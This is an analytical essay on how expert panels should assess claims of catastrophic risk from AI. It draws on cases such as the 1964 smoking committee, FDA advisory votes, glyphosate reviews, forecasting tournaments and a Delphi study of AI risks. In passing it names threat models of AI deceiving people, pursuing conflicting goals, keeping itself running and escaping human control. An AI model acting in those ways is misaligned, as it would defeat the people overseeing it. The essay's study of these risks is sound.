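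### Whether the risk deserves priority

The signatories of the one-sentence statement of May 2023 declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". No experiment could settle whether it should be. Experts can advise on how likely extinction is and what might prevent it, but how much priority this risk should get relative to poverty or unemployment also depends on what people value.

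*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a treaty under which an expert council would have to approve any loosening of limits on AI. Governments might weigh mass unemployment against rogue AI differently from the council, or might want more or less caution overall. The experts would have no better claim than the governments to be right on either question.

People can agree that human extinction is unacceptable, as LeCun and Yampolskiy do, and still disagree about how much to give up to avoid a small chance of it. The low share of value disagreements in the podcast study therefore doesn't show that the risk's priority is uncontroversial.

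### How much evidence is enough

Setting aside the question of priority does not keep values out of a panel's other claims. The philosopher Richard Rudner explained why in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, Rudner thought we should require much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question.

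Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one *inductive risk*. Heather Douglas, who revived the argument from inductive risk, thinks scientists have the same duty as everyone else to consider the harm their errors could do. She compares hospitals with courts. Emergency doctors investigate many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

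One objection, associated with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is that scientists should only assign probabilities and let others decide what to accept. Rudner's reply to this kind of objection was that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that 5% is correct. The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that the argument from inductive risk confuses deciding what to believe with deciding how to act. Henschen (2021) argues in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that Douglas and others have refuted neither objection.

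Panel members can act before philosophers resolve this. They can largely follow Jeffrey on the probability of catastrophe by publishing a range and letting governments choose the threshold for action. They have to either print or omit a sentence about whether any method guarantees control, but they can at least tell readers which mistake they were more concerned to avoid.

### Price's argument about dismissing a catastrophe

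Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge, applies this reasoning to AI in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2024). He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Wrongly dismissing a warning about human extinction could lead to billions of deaths, so people who want to dismiss the warning need a far stronger case than people who want it taken seriously. Price was criticising a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged readers to stop talking about an AI "doomsday" and attend to present harms. He argues that the editors could not have had the expertise to rule out the danger, though he doesn't claim to know that it is real.

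A panel reporting a negative finding should make clear whether it found evidence against a claim or only failed to find evidence for it. In 1989 a US Department of Energy panel examined claims that two chemists had produced nuclear fusion in a tabletop experiment. It found no convincing evidence that such "cold fusion" would provide useful energy. *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026) argues that, because a new source of clean energy was at stake, the panel should instead have asked whether there was convincing evidence that nothing interesting was going on. If an AI panel reports "no convincing evidence that AI will escape human control", a hurried reader may think it found convincing evidence that AI will not, which is a much stronger finding.

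Cold fusion also makes Price's argument look too permissive. Mainstream scientists rejected cold fusion within months, and some of its current defenders work in the field, including some who co-wrote *Gatekeeping*. A bar low enough to readmit cold fusion would seem to keep out very little. Someone could demand attention for any alarm by imagining a large enough disaster, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". Price grants in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022) that far more fringe proposals have failed than have been vindicated.

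Price has two replies. The first is that we should rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and the second is that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The second should not carry much weight, because it depends on the estimates that experts have least authority to make. The first is better, especially if somebody must also describe a plausible way for the disaster to happen. Dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to. An invented threat would usually fail both tests, but loss of control of AI passes them because leading researchers take it seriously and can describe how it might happen.

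Price's case is also weaker for drastic responses than for modest ones. Investigating a warning takes few resources. The 1989 panel opposed special funding for cold fusion but was sympathetic to modest support for careful experiments, which seems close to what a low bar requires. A long ban on advanced AI could mean giving up large benefits if the danger were imaginary, and Messinger and colleagues themselves count missing out on something good as a harm. Price's argument gives a panel good reason not to dismiss a catastrophe lightly, but it doesn't show that one is probable or that a drastic response would do more good than harm.

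### When a reassuring calculation may be wrong

An expert who calculates a tiny risk may have made a mistake, and the chance of a mistake can be much larger than the risk itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed this point with the safety reviews of particle colliders as their test case. If X is the catastrophe, its probability is:

P(X) = P(X | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(X | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed)

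The vertical bar means "given that". A safety report gives only the first term on the right, the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound.

Suppose a panel puts the risk at one in a billion (10⁻⁹). Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance (10⁻³) that its argument is flawed, and that the risk is one in ten thousand (10⁻⁴) if it is. Then:

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁷ ≈ 10⁻⁷

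The result is about one in ten million, a hundred times the stated figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so the total would barely change if the panel refined its own estimate to one in a trillion.

The chance of a flaw in the panel's reasoning may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts also make serious errors when they know the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 American nuclear test Castle Bravo predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15 because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium.

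The formula's weak point is the risk if the argument is flawed, which is usually a guess. If that risk were one in ten million instead of one in ten thousand, the total would be about 1.1 in a billion, close to the panel's figure. A panel can rely less on this guess by finding a second argument that does not share the first one's weaknesses. If each argument had an independent one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million.

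For AI, the formula matters mainly when somebody claims that the risk is negligible. AI risk modelling is so undeveloped that the chance of a flaw in such an argument is probably far higher than one in a thousand. The formula barely changes an estimate of 10% if the chance of a flaw is small, and it lowers estimates close to certainty. For example, if an argument concludes that catastrophe is certain, but has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 10% if it were flawed, the overall probability is 91%.

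## Choosing the members, and how membership changes the verdict

The claims a panel has to judge partly determine who should be on it. Security researchers can read the logs that show whether an AI agent broke an instruction, but they may not know whether a novice could grow a pathogen by following a model's advice. Biologists are in the opposite position. Estimating the probability of catastrophe requires both kinds of knowledge, as well as forecasting skill, which neither field's training provides.

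Organisers also have to decide who proposes candidates, and whether developers' employees and people who have taken public positions can be members. The people who know most about the latest AI systems are often the least independent, because many work for the companies that built those systems.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long had this difficulty with the outside committees that advise it on new drugs, because drug companies pay many leading specialists as consultants. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* reports that in the mid-2000s the agency regularly waived members' financial conflicts of interest after weighing the size of the interest and whether its need for the person's services justified the risk. Such a rule is most lenient in the fields that depend most on industry, because experts without ties are hardest to find there. An AI panel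 that followed it would admit the most company employees on the questions where companies already hold most of the evidence.

Members who are not there as scientists can also have conflicts of interest. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has paid less attention to patient and consumer representatives whose organisations take money from drug companies. The equivalent on an AI panel would be a member from a charity or university centre that depends on funding from an AI company or from a donor with strong views about AI risk.

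Whoever draws up the list of candidates can shape the verdict before anyone votes. Governments presumably knew this when they argued over nominations to the UN panel.

### The 1964 smoking committee

Luther Terry, the US Surgeon General, faced all of these choices in 1962, when he set up a committee to assess whether smoking damages health. *Clearing the Air* (LeMaistre, Shopland and Farber, 2024) is an insider account of the committee's work. Charles LeMaistre and Emmanuel Farber were members, and Donald Shopland began photocopying articles for the committee at 18.

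Terry invited health charities, federal agencies, the American Medical Association and the tobacco industry to nominate candidates. The industry's representatives were the president of its lobbying body, the Tobacco Institute, and the scientific director of its research committee. The groups agreed to exclude anyone who had taken a strong public position on either side, and anyone who would represent an organisation. They drew up a list of 155 scientists and doctors, and each group could then strike off any name without giving a reason.

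Only five names came off the list, because they did not meet the criteria. Peter Hamill, the government doctor who ran the selection, said the tobacco representatives had not asked for any removals. He cut the remaining 150 to ten, looking for intelligence, an open mind and a willingness to do the work. He also wanted at least one member whom the industry's research body had originally recommended, and he chose two. President Kennedy approved the list. According to PBS's *This surgeon general's famous report alerted Americans to the deadly dangers*, five of the ten smoked.

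The organisers enforced the ban on public positions strictly. Herman Kraybill, a government scientist, was due to become the study's executive director when he told a reporter that the evidence "definitely suggests" that tobacco is a health hazard. He lost the job before the committee met, and Terry never filled it.

David Rutstein of Harvard Medical School objected that almost everyone who had worked on the problem had taken a stand. He thought the government was holding "a popularity contest" when it should have been picking the best scientists. According to the Cancer History Project, Shopland later said that the rule "pretty much eliminated" anybody who had done research on smoking and health.

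The ten members therefore had to learn the subject as they went. They reviewed about 7,000 articles with help from more than 150 consultants, and reported in January 1964 that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men. The Royal College of Physicians in London had reached largely the same conclusion in 1962, and Terry's predecessor had come close to it in 1959. So excluding the specialists probably didn't change the main finding, but it made the finding harder to dismiss. The tobacco industry had helped choose the members and could have vetoed any of them. LeMaistre and colleagues report that the companies had even praised Terry's fairness.

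The choice of disciplines may have mattered more. None of the ten members came from psychology or the social sciences, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*. The only specialist in habit-forming drugs was a pharmacologist. The committee classed smoking as a habit, not an addiction, and a Surgeon General's report reversed that only in 1988. A psychologist might not have changed the result, because the committee was applying a definition of addiction that was standard at the time.

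A strict version of the 1964 rule would keep Bengio, Hinton and LeCun off an AI panel, along with everyone who signed the extinction statement. It would also be too slow for AI. The ten newcomers in 1964 could spend a year reading because evidence on smoking had built up over decades and the main findings were not going to change. Newcomers to AI who took that long would be reporting on models that companies had already replaced. A panel could compromise by calling people with known positions as witnesses and giving the votes to others, which is close to how the 1964 committee used its consultants.

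The veto is harder to recommend. The tobacco representatives struck no one off the list, perhaps because they thought it fair, or perhaps because the ban on public positions had already removed everyone they would have rejected. Without such a ban, AI companies would have more reason to use a veto.

### What medical panels reveal about membership

Medical panels offer better evidence of how much membership matters in general than one successful committee can, because they vote on many similar questions and researchers can compare the votes.

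*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Genevieve Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed the votes of nearly 1,400 people who served on the FDA's drug committees between 1997 and 2011. A typical member had about a 52% chance of voting in favour of the company whose drug was under review. The chance was about 63% for members whose only financial ties were to that company, and about 84% for those who sat on its advisory board and on no competitor's. Members who also had ties to competitors showed no such tendency to favour the company.

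Money may not have caused this association. A company may invite people onto its board because they already think well of its drugs. The cause matters less when choosing a panel, since the votes lean the same way in either case.

The finding about competitors may not carry over to AI. A member who consults for two rival drug companies has reasons to want a given drug both to succeed and to fail, so the interests may cancel out. But if a panel is judging whether advanced AI in general could cause a catastrophe, every developer stands to lose from an alarming verdict, so a member with ties to four developers could be more conflicted than a member with ties to one.

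Training can also influence a vote when no money is involved. *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus development methods in health care* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) found that clinicians who perform a procedure tended to rate it as appropriate more often than clinicians who do not. The underlying studies covered different procedures and used different methods, so they show the direction of the effect but not a single size for it. The ratings don't show whether surgeons overrate their own work or know better than anyone else when an operation helps.

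Panels can reach different verdicts even when the organisers balance the specialties. Shekelle and colleagues (1998) tested this in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures*. They studied hysterectomy and coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart. Specialist societies nominated experts, and the researchers chose at random within each specialty to form three panels of nine for each procedure. The panels rated the same clinical scenarios separately.

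Any two of the heart panels agreed on 94% to 96% of the scenarios when judging whether the procedure was inappropriate. For hysterectomy, the range was 70% to 88%. These percentages overstate the panels' consistency, because two groups will often agree by chance when one answer is much more common than the other. A statistic called kappa corrects for this, and is 0 when panels agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was about 0.5 for both procedures, which researchers usually call moderate agreement, although it reached 0.83 for judging when the heart procedure was necessary. When Shekelle and colleagues applied the panels' criteria to real patients, one panel's criteria could label twice as many operations inappropriate as another's.

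The panels had the same mix of specialties and the same scenarios, so the differences came from the particular people and how their discussions went. Readers of an AI panel's report can't tell how much of the verdict comes from this kind of luck. A sponsor could find out by giving the same claims to a second panel drawn from the same pool, which would cost little compared with basing a policy on a chance result.

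### When members make the same mistakes

Suppose a panel of five votes on whether a claim is true, and each member is right 70% of the time. If they judge independently, the chance that at least three of them are right is:

P(majority right) = 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 ≈ 0.84

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five members are right. The panel is right more often than any of its members because individual mistakes tend to cancel out.

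Now suppose that three of the five always vote alike, perhaps because they trained together and rely on the same papers. Those three form a majority, so the other two can't change the result, and the panel is right only when the three are, which is 70% of the time.

An organiser can improve this panel by replacing one of the three members with somebody less accurate whose mistakes are independent of the others'. If the newcomer is right only 60% of the time, the panel is right about 76% of the time. This is a strong argument for mixing disciplines on an AI panel. An engineer who has spent her career studying nuclear accidents may know less about language models than the person she replaces and still improve the verdict. Critics of the World Health Organization's early advice on whether COVID-19 was airborne made a similar point about the lack of aerosol scientists among its advisers.

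When members are usually wrong, a majority vote is less accurate than a single member's judgment. If each of five independent members is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time. Experts have no track record on whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so a large and varied panel might not help with that question.

### Two verdicts on glyphosate

Two panels may disagree because they read different evidence or answered different questions, though people tend to blame the members. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classed the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard.

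| | IARC | EFSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged | 17 scientists from 11 countries, whom the agency selected | EFSA staff and experts from EU member states, working from a German draft |
| Question | Can glyphosate cause cancer, alone or in commercial weedkillers? | Can the active ingredient alone cause cancer, and what exposure is safe? |
| Evidence | Published studies and public government reports | These, plus unpublished studies that manufacturers had submitted |

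IARC and EFSA disagreed about glyphosate partly because EFSA assessed the pure ingredient. Some of the evidence of genetic damage came from commercial products, and EFSA noted that their other ingredients might be responsible. This difference matters more than the common explanation, which is that IARC asks whether a substance could ever cause cancer, while regulators ask whether it will do so at realistic doses. EFSA answered the first question too. In 2016 a joint panel of the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization found glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer through diet. That question is narrower than IARC's, so both findings could be correct.

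The rules on evidence probably mattered as well. IARC does not admit unpublished data, and this kept out recent results from a large American study of people who apply pesticides. Aaron Blair, who chaired the IARC group and was also a researcher on that study, said in a court deposition that the missing data would have made glyphosate less likely to meet IARC's criteria, as Reuters reported in 2017. When the researchers published their results in November 2017, they reported no association, among more than 54,000 applicators, between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer that had most concerned IARC. Blair's testimony is unusually helpful because he was on the panel and thought the same people might have reached a different verdict with more evidence.

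The effect of membership is much harder to isolate. Both groups looked at some of the same mouse studies, where certain tumours became more common at higher doses. IARC's members counted this as evidence of cancer. The European reviewers discounted it, partly because the doses were very high and partly because untreated mice in other experiments had developed such tumours at similar rates. The members' judgment may explain the disagreement, but the two bodies also had different rules for interpreting animal studies, and the two groups might have agreed if they had worked under the same rules.

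Critics on both sides still blamed the people involved. Some attacked EFSA for relying on studies that manufacturers had paid for. Others attacked IARC over Christopher Portier, who advised its group without a vote. He had worked part-time for an environmental organisation and later consulted for lawyers suing the manufacturer. These may be fair concerns about independence, but they don't show that membership caused the split. Measuring the effect of membership would require giving both groups the same files and the same question, which nobody has done.

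### Physicists judging their own collider

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, twice had physicists examine whether its Large Hadron Collider could destroy the Earth, for example by creating a black hole that kept growing. The first group, whose members came mostly from universities and institutes elsewhere, reported in 2003. A new group of five, including four from CERN's own theory division, updated the work in 2008. Neither group found any danger. Members of CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, a group of outside scientists who advise the laboratory's governing council, then reviewed and endorsed the 2008 report.

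The legal scholar Eric Johnson argued in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that a court should be wary of CERN's assurances that its collider was safe, because CERN was in effect judging its own project. Even honest reviewers could have been biased, since they worked alongside people who had spent years building the collider, and a finding of danger could have ended the project. Recruiting reviewers from other laboratories would have helped only a little, because particle physicists everywhere were waiting for the results.

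The reviewers' best defence is that outsiders could check their argument. Cosmic rays have been striking the Earth for billions of years, in collisions at least as energetic as the collider's, without destroying it. Critics pointed out that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably fly straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. The 2008 group answered that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole, and that astronomers can see very old stars of both kinds. Any astrophysicist could test that answer against published observations without CERN's help.

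The collider has since run without disaster, but this is little evidence that the reviews were good. Even if the true risk had been one in a thousand, the collider would most likely have run without disaster.

A similar group of reviewers would be a more serious problem at an AI company. If staff report that their model could not escape control, outsiders usually can't repeat the tests and often can't see the full results. Readers then have to trust the reviewers as well as the argument, so the choice of reviewers matters much more.

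### AI experts and skilled forecasters

The most direct evidence on how membership might change a verdict about AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, who had done well in earlier competitions to predict near-term events. The others were mostly specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other threats. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of experts and superforecasters. The organisers later merged these groups, and participants debated again and submitted new forecasts.

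Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that by 2100 AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, while the median superforecaster gave about 2%. For extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. If a panel had to vote on whether the chance of such a catastrophe this century exceeds 5%, the panel's organisers could therefore get a yes by seating these experts and a no by seating these superforecasters.

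Talking may not make the two groups converge. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Karger and colleagues suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views because a forecast for 2100 was unlikely to embarrass them. In line with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

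Several participants offered more mundane explanations in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One doubted that written comment threads were adequate and had wanted to set up calls. Another recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback from mostly anonymous teammates. So the tournament doesn't prove that experts and forecasters would fail to persuade each other in person.

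The Forecasting Research Institute's later paper, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, scored forecasts on the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known. Experts working in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. For instance, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

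The experts deserve some credit for this, but it doesn't show that their estimates of catastrophe are better, because predicting how fast AI will improve is a different task from predicting whether it will kill people. The institute found no meaningful correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risk, so an organiser could not work out whose 2100 estimate to trust by picking the best short-term forecasters.

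The scores do support using a group, because on questions with known answers, pooling the forecasts mattered far more than which kind of person made them. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread), while the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations.

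For distant questions, the institute also rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Hadshar reports that those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts at this task put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for all the AI experts. This is weak evidence, because that top fifth was five people. The superforecasters' advantage at the task also came entirely from predicting one another, and many of them had discussed forecasts together before.

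The experts were also unrepresentative of their professions. Readers of the institute's announcement quoted figures from the full report showing that about 42% of experts, but only 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI catastrophe as a priority. One reader added that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who remained may have been unusually interested in catastrophic risk.

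Deliberate selection can widen the gap much further. In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people because they disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. An organiser could thus change a panel's estimate by a factor of more than 150 by choosing which of these groups to draw it from.

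### Whether knowledge produces concern

Perhaps AI experts worry more than superforecasters because they know more about AI. But people can know a lot about AI without knowing much about AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined whether people who know more about AI safety are also more concerned. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses.

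Many respondents did not know basic AI safety terms. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers.

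Field found a more striking difference between respondents who were familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors) and those who were less familiar with it. Of the familiar group, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AI systems that misbehave, compared with 41% of the less familiar group.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from rejecting its premises. His figures fit that explanation, but they fit the reverse just as well, because people already worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety and learn its terms. The correlation also doesn't show whether the worry is justified, since familiarity with a subject can accompany false beliefs as well as true ones. People who know the vocabulary of astrology are more likely to believe in astrology, just as people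 who know epidemiology are probably more likely to trust vaccines.

The survey's sample is also a problem. Safety researchers made up less than a tenth of respondents, and most of those researchers had come through a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

He also ran a small experiment that tests cause more directly. The survey software randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the choice of text made little difference. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments. But a few minutes of reading is little exposure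 to those arguments, and only 87 people got past this stage.

A better test would be to recruit machine-learning researchers with no settled view, pay some of them to spend several weeks reading the safety literature and its best critics, and compare them with the rest. The 1964 smoking committee resembled this experiment without the comparison group. Its ten members, who had taken no position beforehand, spent a year studying the evidence and then agreed with the specialists the rules had excluded. That suggests the specialists held their view because of the evidence, and not just because of who had chosen to study smoking.

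An AI panel could try something similar by giving some seats to capable people from outside the dispute and recording their estimates before they start and again at the end. The panel would need to take both estimates in private, since newcomers might otherwise change their final answers to fit in. If they moved towards the safety researchers or towards the sceptics, readers would learn something they couldn't learn from a survey of existing experts.

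## Collecting the members' judgments: discussion, voting and openness

The way a chair collects members' views affects what they are willing to reveal, so a panel can reach a poor verdict even when its members hold sound views. A member who hears a famous colleague speak first may keep a doubt to herself. If enough members do this, the panel will report an agreement that doesn't exist, and readers will have no way to tell.

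A chair can let the members talk, have them vote, survey them anonymously in rounds, or have opposing camps debate. Much of the best evidence on these choices comes from the FDA's advisory committees and the US central bank, whose members vote often and leave transcripts. An AI panel that writes one long report is a different sort of body, so their experience is only a guide.

### Free discussion

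Discussion lets members correct each other. A security researcher might think a model is dangerous because it explained one step in growing a pathogen, until a biologist points out that this step isn't the hard part. Adding up votes wouldn't correct that mistake, because votes record members' conclusions but not their reasoning.

Groups are not very good at sharing what their members know. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* reviews research suggesting that members tend to talk about information they already have in common. Explaining something that only one person knows takes effort, and so does asking about it. Some people also stay quiet for fear of looking foolish. This is a serious weakness in a panel whose organisers chose each member for knowing something the others did not.

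The order in which members speak can also affect how candid they are. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, built a mathematical model of a committee whose members all want to appear well informed. In this model, members may suppress what they know and follow earlier speakers whatever order the chair chooses. Asking the most junior person to speak first may therefore help, but it can't guarantee candour.

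Broniatowski and Magee found a related pattern in a real committee when they studied split votes on one of the FDA's medical device panels between 1997 and 2005. Members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, according to RAPS (2013), a professional body for regulatory specialists. If late speakers had simply copied early ones, they would have been in the majority more often. Perhaps the early speakers won over undecided members before the late speakers could raise their objections. The pattern held whether members voted in turn or all at once, so a chair can't remove the influence of speaking order just by having everyone vote at once.

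A powerful chair can also hide disagreement without meaning to. Members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, persistently disagree, often about how many jobs would be lost in bringing inflation down. They still usually appear united, and the University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) attributes this largely to the chair's unusual influence over the decision. The International AI Safety Report could have a similar problem, since its 2024 rules gave the chair the final say over individual phrases.

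An easy precaution is to have every member write down an estimate and their reasons before the first meeting. Members can still give way to others later, but the chair will know that they did and can ask why.

### Voting in turn or at the same time

A vote forces each member to take a position. Until 2007, members of the FDA's advisory committees voted aloud, one after another, and explained their votes as they went. The agency then told them to vote simultaneously and explain afterwards. The votes remained public, as Urfalino and Costa (2010) point out in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, so members can vote simultaneously without voting in secret.

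The FDA was worried about herding, where members follow the votes cast before theirs. If five colleagues have voted yes, a sixth member who has doubts may reason that all five are unlikely to be wrong, and vote yes as well. That may be sensible for her, but anyone counting the votes will then mistake hers for a sixth independent opinion.

Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the 2007 change to estimate how often panellists voted against their own assessment to follow earlier votes. They concluded that about half were willing to do this, and that 9% of the votes cast in turn were herd votes. On a committee of twelve, 9% is about one vote, which is enough to turn an 11–1 split into a unanimous verdict. Temporary members were more prone to herding than regular ones, which is a concern for any AI panel that recruits people for a single report. Nobody can observe a private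 assessment directly, so these figures depend on a model of how people would have voted alone.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* offers a different explanation of the same reform. The researchers collected transcripts of 563 committee meetings held from 1999 to 2016. About 45% of votes were unanimous before the reform, and 26% were afterwards. In the discussions before the votes, members also began to cover a wider range of topics, direct more of their questions to each other, and share the speaking time more equally. The researchers think this is because members who all vote at the same time can't wait to hear what the others say when they vote, so they have to find out beforehand. Once the researchers accounted for how varied the discussion was, the voting method had no clear remaining effect on unanimity.

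That last step is open to doubt, because a contentious drug gives people more to discuss and also splits the vote. Wide discussions and split votes would therefore tend to occur together even if neither caused the other. Both studies favour simultaneous votes, so the dispute over the mechanism doesn't affect the advice.

The verdicts may have improved too. After the change, a smaller share of recommended drugs were later withdrawn or given a boxed warning (a prominent safety warning on the label), even though committees recommended slightly more drugs than before. Evidence on whether a voting rule improves decisions is rare, so this result is valuable. However, it covers only drugs that committees wrongly recommended, not good drugs that they turned down. The reform also came during a controversy over members' conflicts of interest, and other changes from that period may have contributed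 to the improvement.

Some officials would prefer fewer votes. As FDA commissioner, Robert Califf wanted to move away from what he called "gladiator votes", in which a whole meeting comes down to one yes-or-no question. Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?* describes how an opioid meeting held without a vote showed the difficulties of his approach. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* recommends keeping the votes, stating clearly when committees should hold them, and ending sequential voting.

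Whether an AI panel should vote depends on the claim. Members can sensibly vote on whether any known method guarantees control of an AI system. But if they vote on whether the chance of catastrophe exceeds 5%, someone who thinks it is 4.9% and someone who thinks it is 0.01% will both vote no, and readers will learn little about what either believes.

### Delphi rounds and the 2026 study

In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The organisers may repeat this several times. Participants don't know which comments came from the most eminent experts, and they can change their minds without admitting in front of colleagues that they were wrong. But they can't question each other as they could in a meeting, and some drop out.

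*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, applied this procedure to 24 kinds of AI risk. The organisers emailed people from a database of authors, conference attendees and professional contacts, asked participants to nominate colleagues, posted a self-nomination form, and approached others through professional networks. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The organisers invited 826 people from the database or after a colleague's nomination, and 163 of them completed the survey. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, mostly in Europe and North America. The team acknowledges that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

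The first round took place in September 2025. In October the organisers sent out the results with the anonymous comments and invited people to revise their answers. They did the same in November, and 214 people finished all three rounds. The supplement suggests that experts saw feedback on severity, the measure behind the study's main findings, only in the third round.

To rate severity, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would add no new safeguards aimed at AI, and once assuming that those bodies would take practical, cost-effective measures. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

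"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as a global collapse of democracy. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

On current trends, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With the practical measures, all 24 risks remained above 5%, and five remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The table shows the average estimates for some of the risks most relevant to a panel on catastrophe.

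| Risk | Experts who claimed expertise | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 on current trends | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | 125 | About 17% | 9% |
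| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

An AI-assisted crime wave that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe under this definition, so a 21% estimate is not a 21% chance of mass death. The researchers note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for 2030. The difference in definition must explain part of that gap, and the choice of participants may also contribute.

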